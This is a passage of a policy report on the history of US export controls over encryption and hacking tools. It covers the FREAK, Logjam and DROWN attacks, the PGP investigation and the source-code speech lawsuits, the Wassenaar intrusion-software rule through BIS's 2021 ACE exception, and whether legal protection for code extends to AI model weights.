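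SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included several "export cipher suites", combinations of methods that engineers had deliberately weakened to satisfy American law. These suites limited the key that scrambles the data to 40 bits, and the public key, which the two computers use to agree on that data key, to 512 bits. An attacker can use mathematical shortcuts against a public key instead of trying every value, so a 512-bit public key is far weaker than a 128-bit data key.

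Under the next version of the standard, TLS 1.1, programmers were supposed to stop using the export suites, but the main software libraries kept supporting them so that old programs could still connect. This looked safe because a TLS handshake is designed to select the strongest option that both computers support (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017, *A Messy State of the Union*). If that worked, a modern browser would never use a weak cipher, and a server could keep one for customers with old software without putting the others at risk. An operator who removed the weak ciphers risked turning away visitors and saw no benefit.

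Most operators also never made a choice. Many versions of Apache, a popular web server program, had a 512-bit value for export connections written into their code. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a survey of mail servers, found more than a million that used 512-bit values for export connections and only 12 that used another size.

The code that recognised banks also lasted. Microsoft's *Server-Gated Cryptography* shows that the web server in Windows Server 2003 still had the feature. Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's code, removed its version years after the rule ended. By then, according to Mozilla's *Remove SSL step-up code from libssl*, the leftover code appeared to ignore newer security settings when it started second handshakes.

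### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

In 2015 and 2016 researchers showed that attackers could force modern connections to use the weak keys, or use an old protocol to decrypt modern connections. The table gives the work each attack takes and the share of popular websites exposed to it, which comes from the researchers' slides, *The legacy of export grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

| Attack | Made public | Popular sites exposed | Attacker's work |
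|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 10% | About 12 hours and $100 of rented computers for each 512-bit RSA key |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8% | A week for each 512-bit prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 25% | Under 8 hours and $440 of rented computers for one session |

These percentages count sites that an attacker could have exploited, not sites that anyone did.

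FREAK stands for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". RSA is a public-key method that is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Export-strength RSA used 512-bit numbers, which have about 155 digits, and cryptographers had published the first factorization of an RSA number that size in 2000. The attacker must control some point between the browser and the site, such as a Wi-Fi router, and changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-strength RSA. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit key. The browser should then end the connection, because it did not ask for that key and an ordinary RSA handshake doesn't include one. But several widely used libraries had a bug that made them accept the key. The browser then encrypted its secret with the weak key, and an attacker who had factored that key could read and change everything on the connection.

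Factoring an export key took 12 hours, according to slides published by the French security association OSSIR (2015). That is too long to keep a visitor waiting, but many servers made one export key when they started and reused it until they restarted, so the attacker could factor it in advance. The slides also report that 37% of servers with browser-trusted certificates offered export RSA in March 2015, including those of the NSA and the bank HSBC. The share fell to 6.5% after the publicity.

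Logjam uses a similar trick on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. The server picks a large prime *p*, a number *g* and a secret number *b*, and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ᵇ by *p*. The browser picks its own secret *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*. Both can then compute *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*, which becomes the shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b*, which is known as the discrete logarithm problem.

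The attacker again rewrites the browser's request so that the server chooses a 512-bit export prime. The server signs its reply, but the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite. The attacker changes the name back to that of ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and even a browser with no bugs accepts the short prime because the signature is valid.

Breaking one 512-bit prime took about 12 times as much computing as factoring one 512-bit RSA key, according to slides for *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. But nearly all the work depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and use the result against every site that shares that prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that 92% of the exposed popular sites used one of two primes, and they broke both. After that, a single server needed a median of 70 seconds to break each connection. Meanwhile,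 an attacker could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless warning messages.

One exposed server belonged to an outside service that the Australian state of New South Wales used with its online voting system in a 2015 election. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that one of its authors, who had helped develop Logjam, knew of the flaw during the election but could not discuss it publicly because browser makers were still preparing fixes. The authors report that they could have attacked any voter's session.

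DROWN exploits servers that still accepted SSL 2.0, a protocol from 1995, alongside modern TLS, rather than breaking a 512-bit key. The attacker records a modern session, makes altered copies of the encrypted secret in it, and sends them to the server over SSL 2.0 with a 40-bit export cipher. By trying all the 40-bit keys on each reply, the attacker can find out whether the altered copy decrypted to something valid. Thousands of these results reveal the original secret. *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (2021) notes that the attack works whichever version of TLS the recorded session used. A website that refused SSL 2.0 could still be exposed if its owner used the same RSA key on an old mail server that accepted the protocol.

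### How much was the export rule's fault?

FREAK and Logjam depended on 512-bit modes that engineers added to the protocols only to comply with the export rules. FREAK inserts a message that belongs in an RSA handshake only in those modes. DROWN also depended on the rules, but less completely. Without export ciphers, the attacker would have had to break SSL 2.0's next weakest cipher, whose 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long to search for. Another version of DROWN needed less computation and worked even with export ciphers turned off, because it exploited a bug in OpenSSL, a very widely used library. But the bug was in how OpenSSL handled key bytes sent unencrypted, which SSL 2.0 allowed in order to cut keys down to export strength.

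The case against server operators is also strong. The government had lifted the limits 15 years before FREAK. The drop from 37% to 6.5% shows that most operators could switch off export RSA once they had a reason to, so few of them still needed it. If they had switched it off in 2005, FREAK would have affected few sites.

Programmers and protocol designers share the blame, and weak web encryption would have been a problem in 2015 even without the export rules. Beurdouche and colleagues found serious bugs that had nothing to do with export ciphers. One let an attacker impersonate any site to programs using Java's TLS library by skipping most of the handshake, without breaking any key. Adrian and colleagues found a related problem with 1024-bit primes, which the export suites did not allow. Many sites shared the same few primes, and a government able to break just one could have read traffic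 to 18% of popular HTTPS sites.

But the rules made it much more likely that such mistakes would be dangerous. Adrian observes in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* that in FREAK the programmers had implemented each cipher correctly, and the fault came from combining export and ordinary ciphers in one program. The unsigned cipher name in Logjam would have mattered much less if servers had not had a deliberately weak mode to fall back on. Bhargavan, who worked on both attacks, warns that "obsolete crypto can bite you decades later". The government could repeal the rules, but it could not remove the weak code from other people's servers.

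All three attacks exploited the weak encryption given to sites that did not qualify for the special bank certificates, not the certificates themselves. The certificates gave some bank customers better protection in the late 1990s. But to reserve strong encryption for approved sites, officials had to make weak encryption the default for the rest, and in 2015 the websites of a major bank and the NSA still supported the weak encryption.

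## PGP, printed source code and the court cases

Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the export rules because they had licences and foreign sales to lose. Officials had much less leverage over a programmer who gave his work away. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American who was not a professional cryptographer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it came with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write.

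### How PGP left the country

Zimmermann wanted PGP in public hands before anyone could ban it, because a Senate bill that year included a statement that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls sending the program to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists around the world could reach. The other put it on many American bulletin boards and on Usenet, an international system of discussion groups, with the label "US only". Usenet copied the program abroad because the label was only advice. Zimmermann had thought it controlled where the posting went. Volunteers in many countries then improved PGP, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in about ten foreign languages.

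US Customs agents telephoned Zimmermann in February 1993, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, and a grand jury in San Jose began to investigate. Prosecutors subpoenaed his email records, and he could communicate with his former collaborators overseas only through their lawyers. He was suspected of exporting a munition without a licence, which carried up to 51 months in prison, as Arthur reported in the *Independent*.

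The case raised the questions of whether posting a file on an American computer counted as an export and who had posted it. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the Internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann explained that he had always wanted it to spread to people who needed protection from their own governments. He could not say this during the investigation because the law controlled the export whatever its purpose, so a humanitarian motive would mainly have helped prosecutors prove intent.

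On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney in northern California announced that his office would not prosecute anyone over the 1991 posting, and refused to say why. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a court would rule that posting was not exporting or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal, and the prosecutor, William Keane, told the *Wall Street Journal* much the same.

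Zimmermann says the investigation made PGP more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour. If so, the government's enforcement backfired. He had an obvious interest in saying so, although the press did cover the case heavily. Despite its fame, PGP did not come into general use. After the controls had ended, Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule.

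### A book could leave, a disk could not

During the investigation, MIT Press published all of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanning software could read easily. Zimmermann reasoned in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that people could find in a library. The government never challenged the book. In 1997 his company printed the code of a later version, PGP 5.0. Copies went legally to Europe, where people scanned them back into electronic form, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a post to a cryptography mailing list.

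The State Department had already treated printed and electronic source code differently in a dispute with an engineer named Philip Karn. In February 1994 Karn asked whether he needed a munitions licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said no. A week after that answer, he asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a defence article.

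The U.S. State Department (1995) explained its decision in a letter. The public-domain exemption covered only "technical data", meaning information about how to make or use a defence article, and the regulations excluded encryption software from that term. The department said it controlled the disk because the software could encrypt messages, whatever information the disk also contained. Karn's lawyer had shown officials that the files were only text. They replied that a user could turn the text into a working program "with little effort".

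The same was true of a scanned book, with somewhat more effort. The department's distinction therefore depended on how much work a foreigner had to do, and scanning made that work small. The government may also have feared more than the spread of working programs. Zimmermann says that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had particularly worried that PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong encryption. This is one man's memory of a conversation about events 13 years earlier. If it is accurate, the NSA was worried about the spread of information, which the State Department said it was not controlling.

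### Three lawsuits

Karn sued in September 1995. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. He could still hear Karn's constitutional claims, but he rejected them without deciding whether source code was speech. He found that the control did not depend on the ideas in the code and that it met a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. That test lets the government restrict conduct that also expresses something if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and goes no further than that interest requires.

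Karn appealed, but control of encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the speech question. Back in the lower court, Karn stressed that similar code was already available abroad. The government answered that exporting a ready-made product to anyone, anywhere, was a much greater threat than source code on the Internet.

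Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more success in court. He wanted to publish a simple encryption program online and sued in February 1995 after years of argument with officials. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes. In December she held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. American courts are especially hostile to such rules, and the munitions rules lacked the procedural safeguards that might have made the restraint constitutional. Patel reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version of the licensing system in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

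In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision. The ruling covered encryption software in source-code form, as cryptographers use it. In September a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger group, and the order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion, which therefore has no force as precedent. The larger group never heard the case, because the government loosened its rules in January 2000 and the court sent the dispute back to Patel that April.

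Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without one, but not an electronic copy if it contained the controlled software. A district judge upheld the rules in 1998, reasoning that what source code does outweighs what it expresses.

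The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision. The judges held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Under this approach, courts consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges added that national security could outweigh the interest in speech, but the evidence before them did not settle whether it did. They returned the case to the district court to consider the new rules.

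So no appeals court decision on whether the government may require a licence to publish source code was left standing. The Sixth Circuit's holding that source code is protected speech still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it leaves open how much regulation that protection allows. Bernstein's lawyers complained that officials kept changing the rules to derail the case. Diffie and Landau think the government was delighted to avoid a Supreme Court ruling. Whatever the motive, each time officials moved or relaxed the controls, the courts had to start again on a different rule.

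### The notice requirement of 2000

The January 2000 rule let people post publicly available encryption source code online without an export licence. When they posted it, they had to notify the Commerce Department and, according to Bernstein's lawyers, the NSA. Developers could post code on the same terms if it was free to read but businesses had to pay to use it, but they needed export approval before selling a licence to a foreign customer.

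Anyone who published the same code on paper did not have to notify anyone, and Bernstein went back to court over this and other differences. Diffie and Landau also suspected that the notification requirement was unconstitutional, and they thought it had little use because the intelligence agencies presumably watched the Web anyway.

At a hearing in October 2002, the Justice Department's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research (McCullagh, 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*). Patel dismissed the case in 2003 and told Bernstein that he could return if a serious threat of enforcement arose. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case was dismissed for lack of standing, meaning that he had not shown the kind of injury that lets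 someone sue. Researchers had gained an exemption based on their purpose, but it was a government lawyer's assurance, not part of the regulations.

### Purpose can be checked only before release

When a company sells software to foreign customers under licence, officials can examine each buyer and declared use, and refuse individual sales. When software is published, officials have to decide once, before anyone has downloaded it. The only purpose they can examine at that point is the author's, which tells them little about what strangers will do with the program. Junger wanted to teach, Bernstein to do research and Zimmermann to protect dissidents, but an intelligence service that downloaded their programs would have got the same code as a student.

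After release, officials knew from the notice that a program existed, but the notice gave them no power to stop a particular user. Punishing the author might have deterred the next one, but it would not have brought back any copies. The first release didn't need to be in a convenient form either, because once one European had scanned the PGP book, others could copy the code without the book or an American exporter.

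The government's argument about ready-made products has some merit, since most people used only the encryption that came with their software, and controls on commercial exports could still limit that. But a foreign government or criminal group needed only one competent programmer to use the published code, and a purpose test is supposed to catch those users.

### Does the speech argument cover model weights?

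Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Publishing them has the same practical effect as publishing PGP, but the legal argument that helped Bernstein and Junger applies less well to weights.

Both courts that protected source code relied on the fact that people read it. The Sixth Circuit called it the most precise way for programmers to communicate ideas about cryptography, and distinguished it from object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes directly. Nobody learns an idea by reading through an AI model's billions of weights, and researchers study them by running software on them. The State Department's argument that Karn's disk was a working product is therefore stronger for weights than it was for readable text.

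Legal scholars had already disagreed about how far to extend protection to code. Some accepted the result in Bernstein but thought Patel had moved too fast in treating all source code as speech. They argued that courts should consider the form in which someone distributes code and its intended audience, because people often share code simply to run it. Most releases of weights would do badly on that test. Lee Tien, who supported Bernstein's case with a written declaration, proposed a broader starting point. As *Encryption Source Code* (2000) summarises it, the First Amendment should presumptively cover any act by which a speaker means to produce understanding in a hearer through the conventional meaning of what is said. The paper and training code released alongside weights would easily pass Tien's test, but the weights themselves have no conventional meaning for a reader to understand, and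 developers usually post them to give people a working tool.

The best reply starts from the Sixth Circuit's analogy to a musical score, which most people can't read but which is still protected because specialists use it to communicate. Scientists who publish weights let others check their results and examine how a model works, which is a form of scientific exchange even if the reader needs a computer. The Sixth Circuit also held that having a function isn't enough to remove protection. A court that took this view could treat a licence requirement for publishing weights as a prior restraint, which the government would have to justify.

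The loophole for printed code would be impractical for large AI models. If each weight takes 16 bits and prints as four characters, a model with 70 billion weights would fill about 93 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. A developer who wanted to publish the weights would have to do so electronically, and the courts never settled how far the government can control electronic publication.

Even a ruling that model weights are speech might not protect their release. Under the Sixth Circuit's standard, the government could still win by showing that the danger is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. This would be easier to show for a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons than for a 1990s cipher, and harder if a foreign developer had already published an equivalent model.

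## The 2013 intrusion-software rule and its narrowing

In the 1990s officials controlled encryption so that American agencies could go on reading foreigners' messages. The next big attempt to control software had nearly the opposite aim, to keep repressive governments from spying on activists. During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread across the Middle East and North Africa from late 2010, it emerged that such governments were doing this with software from Western companies. Human-rights organisations sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that activists said had helped it to torture dissidents. In Britain, Privacy International and other campaign groups pressed ministers to stop such regimes from buying programs that intercept email, instant messages and webcam data.

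Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the new controls to these scandals. In 2013 the British and French governments negotiated the addition of two kinds of product to the Wassenaar dual-use list. Equipment for monitoring traffic across a national Internet network caused little trouble, but governments, companies and researchers argued for the next eight years about the other kind, products connected with intrusion software.

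### What the 2013 text covered

A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. First, its makers must have designed or modified it "to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat protective countermeasures" on a computer or other networked device. Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Second, the program must either extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software, asset-tracking programs that owners install themselves and a few other tools.

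Neither condition depends on who runs the program or whether the computer's owner agreed. An exploit meets both whether a criminal uses it on a company's servers or the company pays a tester to do so.

The Wassenaar states did not require licences for intrusion software itself. They listed the things that people use to make and run it, which have these numbers on the American control list:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for "communication with" it (4A005 and 4D004)
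- software specially designed for developing or producing those systems (4D001.a)
- "technology", meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software (4E001.c) or for developing, producing or using the systems (4E001.a)

They chose this indirect method because defenders constantly exchange samples of malicious code. The controls were aimed at the packages that spyware companies sell to police forces and intelligence agencies. Hinck's example is RCS, from the Italian firm Hacking Team. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the controls were not meant to restrict exploits, which people could still research, develop and sell.

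### Four products tested against the text

The table shows how the controls apply to four products under the 2013 text as BIS interpreted it in 2015 and under the American rule that eventually took effect.

| Product | 2013 text, as BIS read it in 2015 | American rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware console | Controlled | Controlled, and almost every foreign sale needs a licence |
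| Commercial penetration-testing framework | Controlled | Controlled, but most customers can have it without a licence |
| Exploit sent to a software maker as a bug report | Code not controlled, but unpublished instructions for building it controlled | Neither controlled |
| Automatic patching tool | Maker's own updater not controlled, but some third-party tools arguably controlled | Not controlled if the owner authorises the update and the result is not itself a hacking tool |

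The negotiators had spyware consoles in mind. An officer uses such a console to plant a program on somebody's phone, send it commands and collect what it finds, so the console delivers, operates and communicates with intrusion software.

A penetration-testing framework does the same for a client who has agreed to be attacked, and BIS acknowledged in 2015 that the entries covered such products. The difference is the network owner's consent, which is not a property of the software. In a critique sent to BIS, Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, warned that the rule would control the features of Metasploit, Nmap and Scapy, three widely used security tools (Bratus 2015). This overstated the danger, since all three are free and export rules do not cover published software. The controls would mainly have affected commercial frameworks, such as those from Immunity and Core Security,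 which Bratus credits with inventing the approach.

BIS told researchers that when they reported a bug to a foreign company, they could include exploit code without a licence, because the control list did not cover intrusion software itself. They could also explain the flaw and its causes. But instructions for making an exploit that reliably defeats a machine's protections counted as controlled technology, unless the parties expected the information to become public.

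Bratus replied that this was the information software makers needed most. They give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block, so a researcher has to show that an attack gets through. A maker who receives only the code typically writes a patch that blocks that code without fixing the underlying flaw. With industrial control systems, which are hard to update, the maker may want the details to stay secret permanently. Under BIS's reading, the researcher could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing those details.

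BIS said that the rule did not cover automatic updaters, because they work with a computer's protections instead of defeating them. That is true of an updater that the original maker builds in. But power companies and banks run programs that their makers stopped supporting years ago. Bratus and Shubina pointed out that an outside firm that patches such a program has to get past its integrity checks and insert new instructions, which is what the definition describes. BlackICE, the first commercially successful personal firewall for Windows, patched the core of the operating system to install itself.

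The words "communication with" caused further trouble. Antivirus companies study malicious code by running it in a sealed environment and interacting with it. In 2015 Cisco released a tool that exploited a flaw in a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their locked files. Bratus argued that the entries covered software built to deliver or communicate with such a tool. BIS had said it knew of no defensive products the rule would cover apart from penetration-testing tools, and it invited people to name others.

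### The American proposal of May 2015

BIS published its proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015 and allowed two months for comments. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and the only licence exception was for certain exports to or for the US government. Many testing tools contained encryption, and their makers could already export them under the encryption exception after a review. The proposal would have removed that exception, although BIS expected to compensate by issuing broad licences for some customers and countries. A company would have needed a licence even to send a testing tool to its own foreign subsidiary.

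BIS would consider the customer and purpose of a sale only once an exporter had applied for a licence. It promised to look favourably on sales to most American subsidiaries, to business partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case, partly on whether they fitted the American interest in promoting human rights. Exporters would therefore have had to file paperwork even for the sales BIS favoured.

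BIS would presumptively deny licences for products that "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides a program inside an operating system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Applicants had to explain how their product excluded these functions, and BIS could demand the relevant source code. BIS later explained that a zero-day exploit by itself needed no licence. But if a company built one into a controlled product, or specially programmed a delivery tool to use one, BIS would presume that the product was "offensive by design".

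BIS used a technical feature as a proxy for purpose, and it was a poor one. Bratus noted that antivirus products use rootkit techniques to watch for attackers. Whether a flaw is a "zero-day" also depends on who knows about it at a given moment, so it can be a zero-day to one organisation and already known to another. On a broad reading, any framework that lets testers load their own exploits supports zero-days.

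The proposal drew 264 comments, and most of the best-known ones were hostile. Google (2015) called it "dangerously broad and vague" and said it would have to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Google had an interest in giving a high number, but the claim was plausible because its engineers in many countries discussed flaws in emails, code reviews, bug trackers and sometimes in person, and sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague counted as an export even inside the United States. Two Google employees quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls* wanted a standing exception for anyone who reported a flaw to the manufacturer to get it fixed.

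Testers worried mostly about delay. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security, gave Bratus the example of an American company that owns a copy of Canvas, a commercial testing tool. A foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Criminals could start attacking at once, but the company would have to either wait days or weeks for a licence or run the tool from the United States, which would probably mean loosening the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in.

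Universities faced a different problem. Bratus's group had studied the security of "smart grid" equipment under a confidentiality agreement, which it needed in order to examine the devices. The exemption for published research would not have covered the findings that the agreement kept out of print, and many of the graduate students in such groups are foreign nationals. Confidential training courses, which Bratus described as the main source of income for leading security conferences, had the same problem.

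The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed a real purpose test. In its *RIN 0694 AG49 SIA Comments on Cybersecurity*, it asked BIS to exclude software that companies use for "defensive measures", a term also used in bills then before Congress. This would have matched the rule's aim better than the zero-day policy did, but BIS would have had to trust exporters' accounts of the use, because the same program can serve attackers or defenders.

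### Was the Wassenaar text at fault, or the American version?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, mostly blamed BIS. EFF (2015) noted that Britain had implemented the same agreement without affecting vulnerability reports or the tools people use to unlock their own phones. It argued that the American proposal went much further and ignored protections in Wassenaar's general notes.

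BIS's own choices would have caused much of the damage: the missing exceptions, the zero-day policy and the loss of the encryption exception. But the entries that covered testing frameworks and, on Bratus's reading, malware sandboxes came directly from the Wassenaar text.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own suggests that the 2013 Wassenaar text could cause trouble even before the United States had adopted its rule. Researchers there win prizes for breaking into phones and browsers, and the manufacturers then receive the details so that they can fix the flaws. In September 2015 the main sponsor, Hewlett-Packard, pulled out of the contest planned for Tokyo that November, citing the complexity of getting import and export licences in Wassenaar countries. The American rule was still only a proposal, but Japan had already adopted the 2013 controls. No government had refused Hewlett-Packard a licence,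 but the company decided that the legal risk was not worth taking.

Bratus went further and predicted that the rule would favour attackers. Defenders depend on automated tools because they have to protect whole organisations, and the rule covered tools that generate exploits or work with them. If defenders had fallen behind as a result, the rule would have fully backfired. The United States never put the proposal into force, so it is unknown whether this would have happened there. The evidence does show a real burden on research and a plausible risk to security.

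### The human-rights case for a control

Even the critics largely accepted the aim. Bratus asked BIS to narrow the entries to the mass-surveillance software that had prompted them.

The case for some control rested on a gap in the law. American end-use rules covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, but not spying on journalists. Apart from older controls on encryption and eavesdropping devices, officials had little power to stop the sale of an unlisted product to a secret police force that was not on the Entity List. Listing a product would make the company ask permission before selling it, and officials could then consider what the buyer was likely to do. Campaigners also had good reason to focus on the console, the product repressive governments were paying for. It let agencies with few skilled hackers break into phones.

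Privacy International supported controls but said the American draft lacked clear protections for security research, and it urged researchers, lawyers and campaigners to submit comments. Hinck says human-rights and Internet-freedom groups joined industry in opposing the proposal. By 2015 the debate was mainly about whether anyone could define spyware without also covering the tools that defenders use against it.

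The other 2013 entry shows that governments could sometimes do this. It covers equipment for monitoring a national network only if the equipment analyses the content of traffic on a backbone that carries data for a city or country, extracts and indexes selected content, searches it by identifiers tied to individuals, and maps a person's relationships. A firewall or an office network monitor does not do all of that. BIS received far fewer comments on this entry than on the others. The purpose of such a system is fairly clear from its design, whereas a spyware console and a testing framework differ mainly in whether the target has agreed to the intrusion.

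### The retreat of 2016 and 2017

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal, and a House committee questioned officials about it. *Information Security Controls* (2021), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), groups the objections into three: the entries covered more than intended, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research. BIS decided that redrafting its own rule could not solve these problems and went back to the other Wassenaar states.

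In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the main industry associations in a public letter that the United States had proposed to "eliminate the controls" on some of the intrusion-software items and would keep negotiating over the rest (quoted in Steptoe 2021). She also promised that the benefits of controlling purpose-built tools would have to outweigh the harm to American cybersecurity. But the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and in December 2016 the other members did not accept narrower language.

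The American delegation tried again a year later, with help from security specialists such as Katie Moussouris, and in December 2017 the members agreed on three changes:

- They replaced "operation" and "communication with" in the main entries with "command and control". A sandbox that only runs malicious code and watches it no longer fits the description well, while a spyware console still does.
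- They excluded technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- They excluded software that only delivers updates, if the owner or administrator of the system authorises them and the updated program is not itself intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

The exemption for disclosure was a new kind of provision for this part of the list. An engineer can usually classify a product by examining it, but since 2017, classifying an explanation of an exploit has also required knowing who will receive it and why. The explanation is exempt if it goes to someone responsible for fixing the flaw, to get it fixed, but the same text is controlled if it goes to someone who wants to use the flaw.

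Moussouris welcomed the changes as fixes for the industry's complaints. Hinck was less sure, because the definition of intrusion software had not changed and could still cover legitimate tools. The exemption also applied only to technical information, not software. The entries still covered "generation", so tools that automatically find flaws and generate exploits to prove them remained on the list. Bratus had defended these tools as an important advance for software makers.

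### The 2021 rule and licence exception ACE

The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes within months, but this time it took almost four years. BIS published an interim rule on 21 October 2021, put it into effect on 7 March 2022 and revised it that May. According to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), a law firm's alert to clients, the Commerce Department wanted to ensure that American companies were not "fueling authoritarian practices".

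The rule kept the licence requirement proposed in 2015 but lifted it for most sales through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Under the 2015 proposal, a seller would have needed a licence to supply a bank in Germany, because the requirement covered every country except Canada. ACE lets the seller supply the bank without filing anything with BIS. BIS also dropped the presumption against licensing zero-day products and told companies that it would not ask for the details of their exploits.

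The licence exception ACE sorts buyers mainly by country and type. A Chinese bank or insurer, or an American company's subsidiary in China, can get a controlled tool without a licence, but a Chinese ministry cannot. ACE restricts government buyers in more countries than it does private buyers. In three of those countries, Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus, national incident-response teams can still receive the tools for defensive work and for investigating attacks.

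BIS defined "government" to include utilities and transport companies in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. This settles in advance the kind of dispute over partly state-owned telephone companies that followed the encryption rule of 2000. State-owned banks still count as banks. The definition also covers anyone acting on a government's behalf. One commenter warned that people would have to check a foreign researcher's government ties before discussing a flaw. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the provision, because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through a contractor.

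The rule also restricts information less than software. If no other restriction applies, an American may explain an exploit even to a Chinese government body responsible for fixing the flaw, because the disclosure exemption depends on the recipient's role and not on whether it is a government. Sending the same body a controlled testing tool for the same purpose requires a licence.

Under the last condition, a seller cannot rely on ACE if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to compromise a computer system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. This is the only condition that refers to consent, which separates a spyware console from a testing framework. Spyware reads a phone without its owner's permission, and a warrant gives the police legal authority but not the owner's consent. On the plain wording, then, a company cannot use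 ACE to sell spyware to any foreign police force, even in a friendly country. A tester whose client has agreed to the attack can still use the exception.

The rule still depends on what the seller knows. A buyer in Germany who says a testing framework is for checking a corporate network can get it without a licence unless a red flag appears. Commenters asked BIS when a seller in this business would have "reason to know" of illicit surveillance, and BIS referred them to its general advice about knowing one's customer.

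BIS has had to apply the purpose tests to some awkward cases, including training outside public courses. Its guidance for such training is to ask who is receiving it and why, what the trainer will hand over, and what the trainees will do with it. Exercises that teach a company's staff to find and fix weaknesses can qualify for the exemptions, but training a foreign organisation to exploit a flaw in support of an attack cannot. In one of BIS's examples, an American security chief plans to train the defenders of a partner company in a restricted country. The trainer can give controlled material to the partner's staff without a licence, but needs one if the partner also invites a few government officials and their consultants.

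The guidance also contains a gap. BIS treats a program that meets the definition of intrusion software as ordinary intrusion software, which is not on the control list, even if it can also deliver or command other intrusion software. That makes sense for an exploit that a tester plants on a machine to launch others. But a spyware company could try to use the same reasoning by moving some of the console's functions into the program on the victim's phone. The company would still have to get past the older encryption and eavesdropping controls, and the gap does not cover a separate console.

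### Burden and benefit since 2022

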